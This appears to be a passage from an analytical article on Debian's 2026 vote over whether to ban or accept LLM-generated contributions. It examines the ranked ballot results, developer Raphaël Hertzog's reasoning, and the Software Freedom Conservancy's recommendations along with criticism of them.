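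Debian's voters rank the options and may rank several equally. Debian first compares each option with "none of the above" and drops any that too few voters prefer to it (fewer than 49, in this case) or that lacks the required majority. It then compares the remaining options in pairs. For example, a voter who ranks F above E and E above B adds one vote each for F over E, F over B and E over B. An option that beats all the others wins. If none does, for example because voters collectively prefer B to E, E to F and F to B, Debian uses a tie-breaking procedure. In August, E beat every other option. B came closest, losing by 55 votes.

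The ban needed a 3 to 1 majority because it would have amended the Social Contract, which sets out Debian's commitments to its users and to free software. With 257 voters against it, the ban needed 771 in favour, but it fell well short of even a simple majority.

Two other options opposing LLMs also beat "none of the above". The ban on LLM output did so narrowly, by 213 to 192, and the climate statement by 225 to 176. Debian's developers therefore preferred some restriction to doing nothing, but they preferred E to both options by around a hundred votes.

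E does little for either of the aims discussed above. Under E, contributors should avoid material "whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify", but disclosure is encouraged rather than required, so Debian will have no complete record of generated patches. Pogorelec points out that Debian added no new check and only restated its existing one, human review. A total ban may have been disproportionate, but it doesn't follow that E is sufficient. B or D would have given Debian better records with little extra work.

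### What the rankings can't show

A voter could accept all four grounds that Geiger's proposal gave for the ban (copyright, quality, community and ethics) and still rank it low, so the result should not be read as a verdict on the objections. *Programming and GR 2026 002*, in which a Debian developer goes through the ballot, calls the current state of LLMs disastrous. But the developer objects that the ban disregards future models without today's problems, and notes that changes to the Social Contract are deliberately hard to reverse.

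Since 213 voters preferred G to "none of the above" and only 144 preferred the ban to it, at least 69 people would have accepted a bar on LLM output but did not prefer the ban to doing nothing. They may have wanted to keep using LLMs for research, disliked amending the Social Contract, or had some other reason.

Similarly, 225 votes for the climate statement over "none of the above" don't mean that 225 developers consider the climate a deal-breaker. The winning option had 281 such votes, and only 425 people voted, so at least 81 of them (281 + 225 − 425) ranked both above "none of the above". These voters can hardly have agreed with every word of both texts, since the climate statement condemns LLM use and the winning option declines to take sides.

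"None of the above" is ambiguous too. It would have left Debian without a position, which might suit both developers who wanted to use LLMs freely and those who agreed with Lieberman-Berg that it was too early to decide. The lists of seconders don't help much either, because a developer may second an option just to get it on the ballot. Andreas Tille seconded both B, which allows LLMs, and H, which condemns their use. Johannes Schauer Marin Rodrigues seconded both the ban and D, which describes banning LLMs as unenforceable.

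The rankings do show substantial opposition to LLMs in Debian. Excluding voters with no preference in each comparison, 29% ranked the ban above the winning option, and 39% ranked the climate statement above it. One developer quoted by Slashdot regretted that the winning text didn't acknowledge the concerns of this "very large minority". The winning option's author wants to revisit the question in about two years.

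That seems sensible, since AI policies often change. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 AI policy files, 84 of them created in 2026, and found that projects had already revised 51% of them. A ban that a project can easily revise is also easier to justify than a permanent one because mistakes do less harm, but Geiger's ban would have been unusually hard to undo.

### Hertzog's ballot

Hertzog shared the objections but still voted against a ban, and he explained his reasoning two days before voting closed. He wrote that he would make LLMs disappear if he had a magic wand. He thinks the AI race currently does more harm than good, and he would forbid new data centres unless the companies also built enough renewable energy to power them.

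But he was voting on a rule for Debian. He expected LLMs to help some of the next generation learn computing, and even Debian packaging, so refusing them completely would make it harder to attract newcomers. He also knew of developers who would probably leave if Debian banned LLMs, and assumed that others would leave if it accepted them. He thought a political statement by Debian would achieve very little in return, because such statements have a negligible impact on policymakers. He decided it was more important to say clearly whether Debian accepts LLM contributions than to make such a statement.

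He ranked B and D highest because they would accept LLM contributions while acknowledging the concerns. He put F and H next, which discourage LLMs without forbidding them, and then E, which he thought did not acknowledge the concerns. He ranked "none of the above" below E, and put G, A and C last. The winning option was therefore only his third preference, even though he wanted Debian to accept LLM contributions.

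Hertzog is probably right about policymakers, but Vernon hoped to influence other free software projects, where Debian may have more effect. It's FOSS calls Debian a leader whose decision to accept generated code will set a precedent, and a refusal could presumably have set one too. Hertzog's argument is stronger against the climate case for a ban, which depends on governments or AI companies changing what they do, than against a case based on the habits of free software developers.

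He also suggested a compromise in which each maintainer or team could refuse generated contributions in the part of Debian they look after. This would let objectors act on their views without binding everyone else, and it might keep some of them from leaving. It isn't a complete answer, since objectors would still belong to a project that distributes generated code. F would have made this freedom explicit, but the winning text omits it. Hertzog twice hesitated to publish his views for fear of damaging friendships, and was glad the ballot was secret.

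### The Conservancy's recommendations

The Software Freedom Conservancy considered bans from the point of view of the whole free software movement. Its *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026) explains that it convened half its staff and a group of volunteers in November 2025. They all concluded that outright bans "as a sole approach" were no longer a good strategic choice. In June 2026, the Conservancy published 14 recommendations, in order of importance, for people who have decided to use LLMs in their contributions.

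Software Freedom Conservancy doesn't ask projects to lift their bans. It supports maintainers who accept no generated contributions, and says everyone should respect their decisions. A ban may be right for one overloaded project, but the Conservancy worries that a movement that did nothing except ban LLMs could fall further behind proprietary software.

Some of the recommendations would reduce the drawbacks of a ban. A project that refuses generated code should thank anyone who submits it and gently explain why it can't accept the contribution, as it would with a newcomer's weak first patch. This takes almost no effort and might keep someone who would happily write the next patch by hand. The Conservancy also wants employers to stop ordering developers to use LLMs, since some contributors have little choice.

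Other recommendations describe what a project could ask for instead of a ban. The Conservancy calls full disclosure "a moral imperative". It says contributors should record which system they used, its version and how it helped, in a machine-readable form. They should also keep their prompts and notes, which the community should archive like source code. These records would be useful in a copyright dispute, but they don't reduce the harm that ethical objectors complain about. The Conservancy also says contributors should submit unreviewed generated changes only where a project has set aside a place for them. It defers to specialists on environmental and other social questions, apart from advising people not to use an LLM for every problem and to interrupt one that is doing useless work.

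Lars Wirzenius, a free software developer who rejects LLMs, agreed that people like him deserve support but was disappointed by much of the rest. He compared LLMs to smoking, a systemic problem that individuals can't solve by making better choices, and thought that several of the recommendations relied on everyone behaving well. He saw no reason for contributors to disclose their use of an LLM when doing so makes a project more likely to reject their patch. He had rarely seen anyone shunned for using LLMs, though he had seen projects block people who carried on after being told to stop. He also objected that the Conservancy judged the tools only by their effect on software freedom.

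Wirzenius's point about disclosure is good, but it counts even more against bans, which give contributors a stronger reason to hide their use of LLMs. The comparison with smoking supports rules over advice, but it doesn't show that each project needs a total ban. A restaurant's smoking ban doesn't have to cover what its customers do at home. The Conservancy mentions the environment, though Wirzenius is right that it doesn't weigh environmental harm against the improvements to free software that it hopes for. Its recommendations are unlikely to persuade a maintainer who bans LLMs because of the climate, but she could still follow the advice on turning people down politely.
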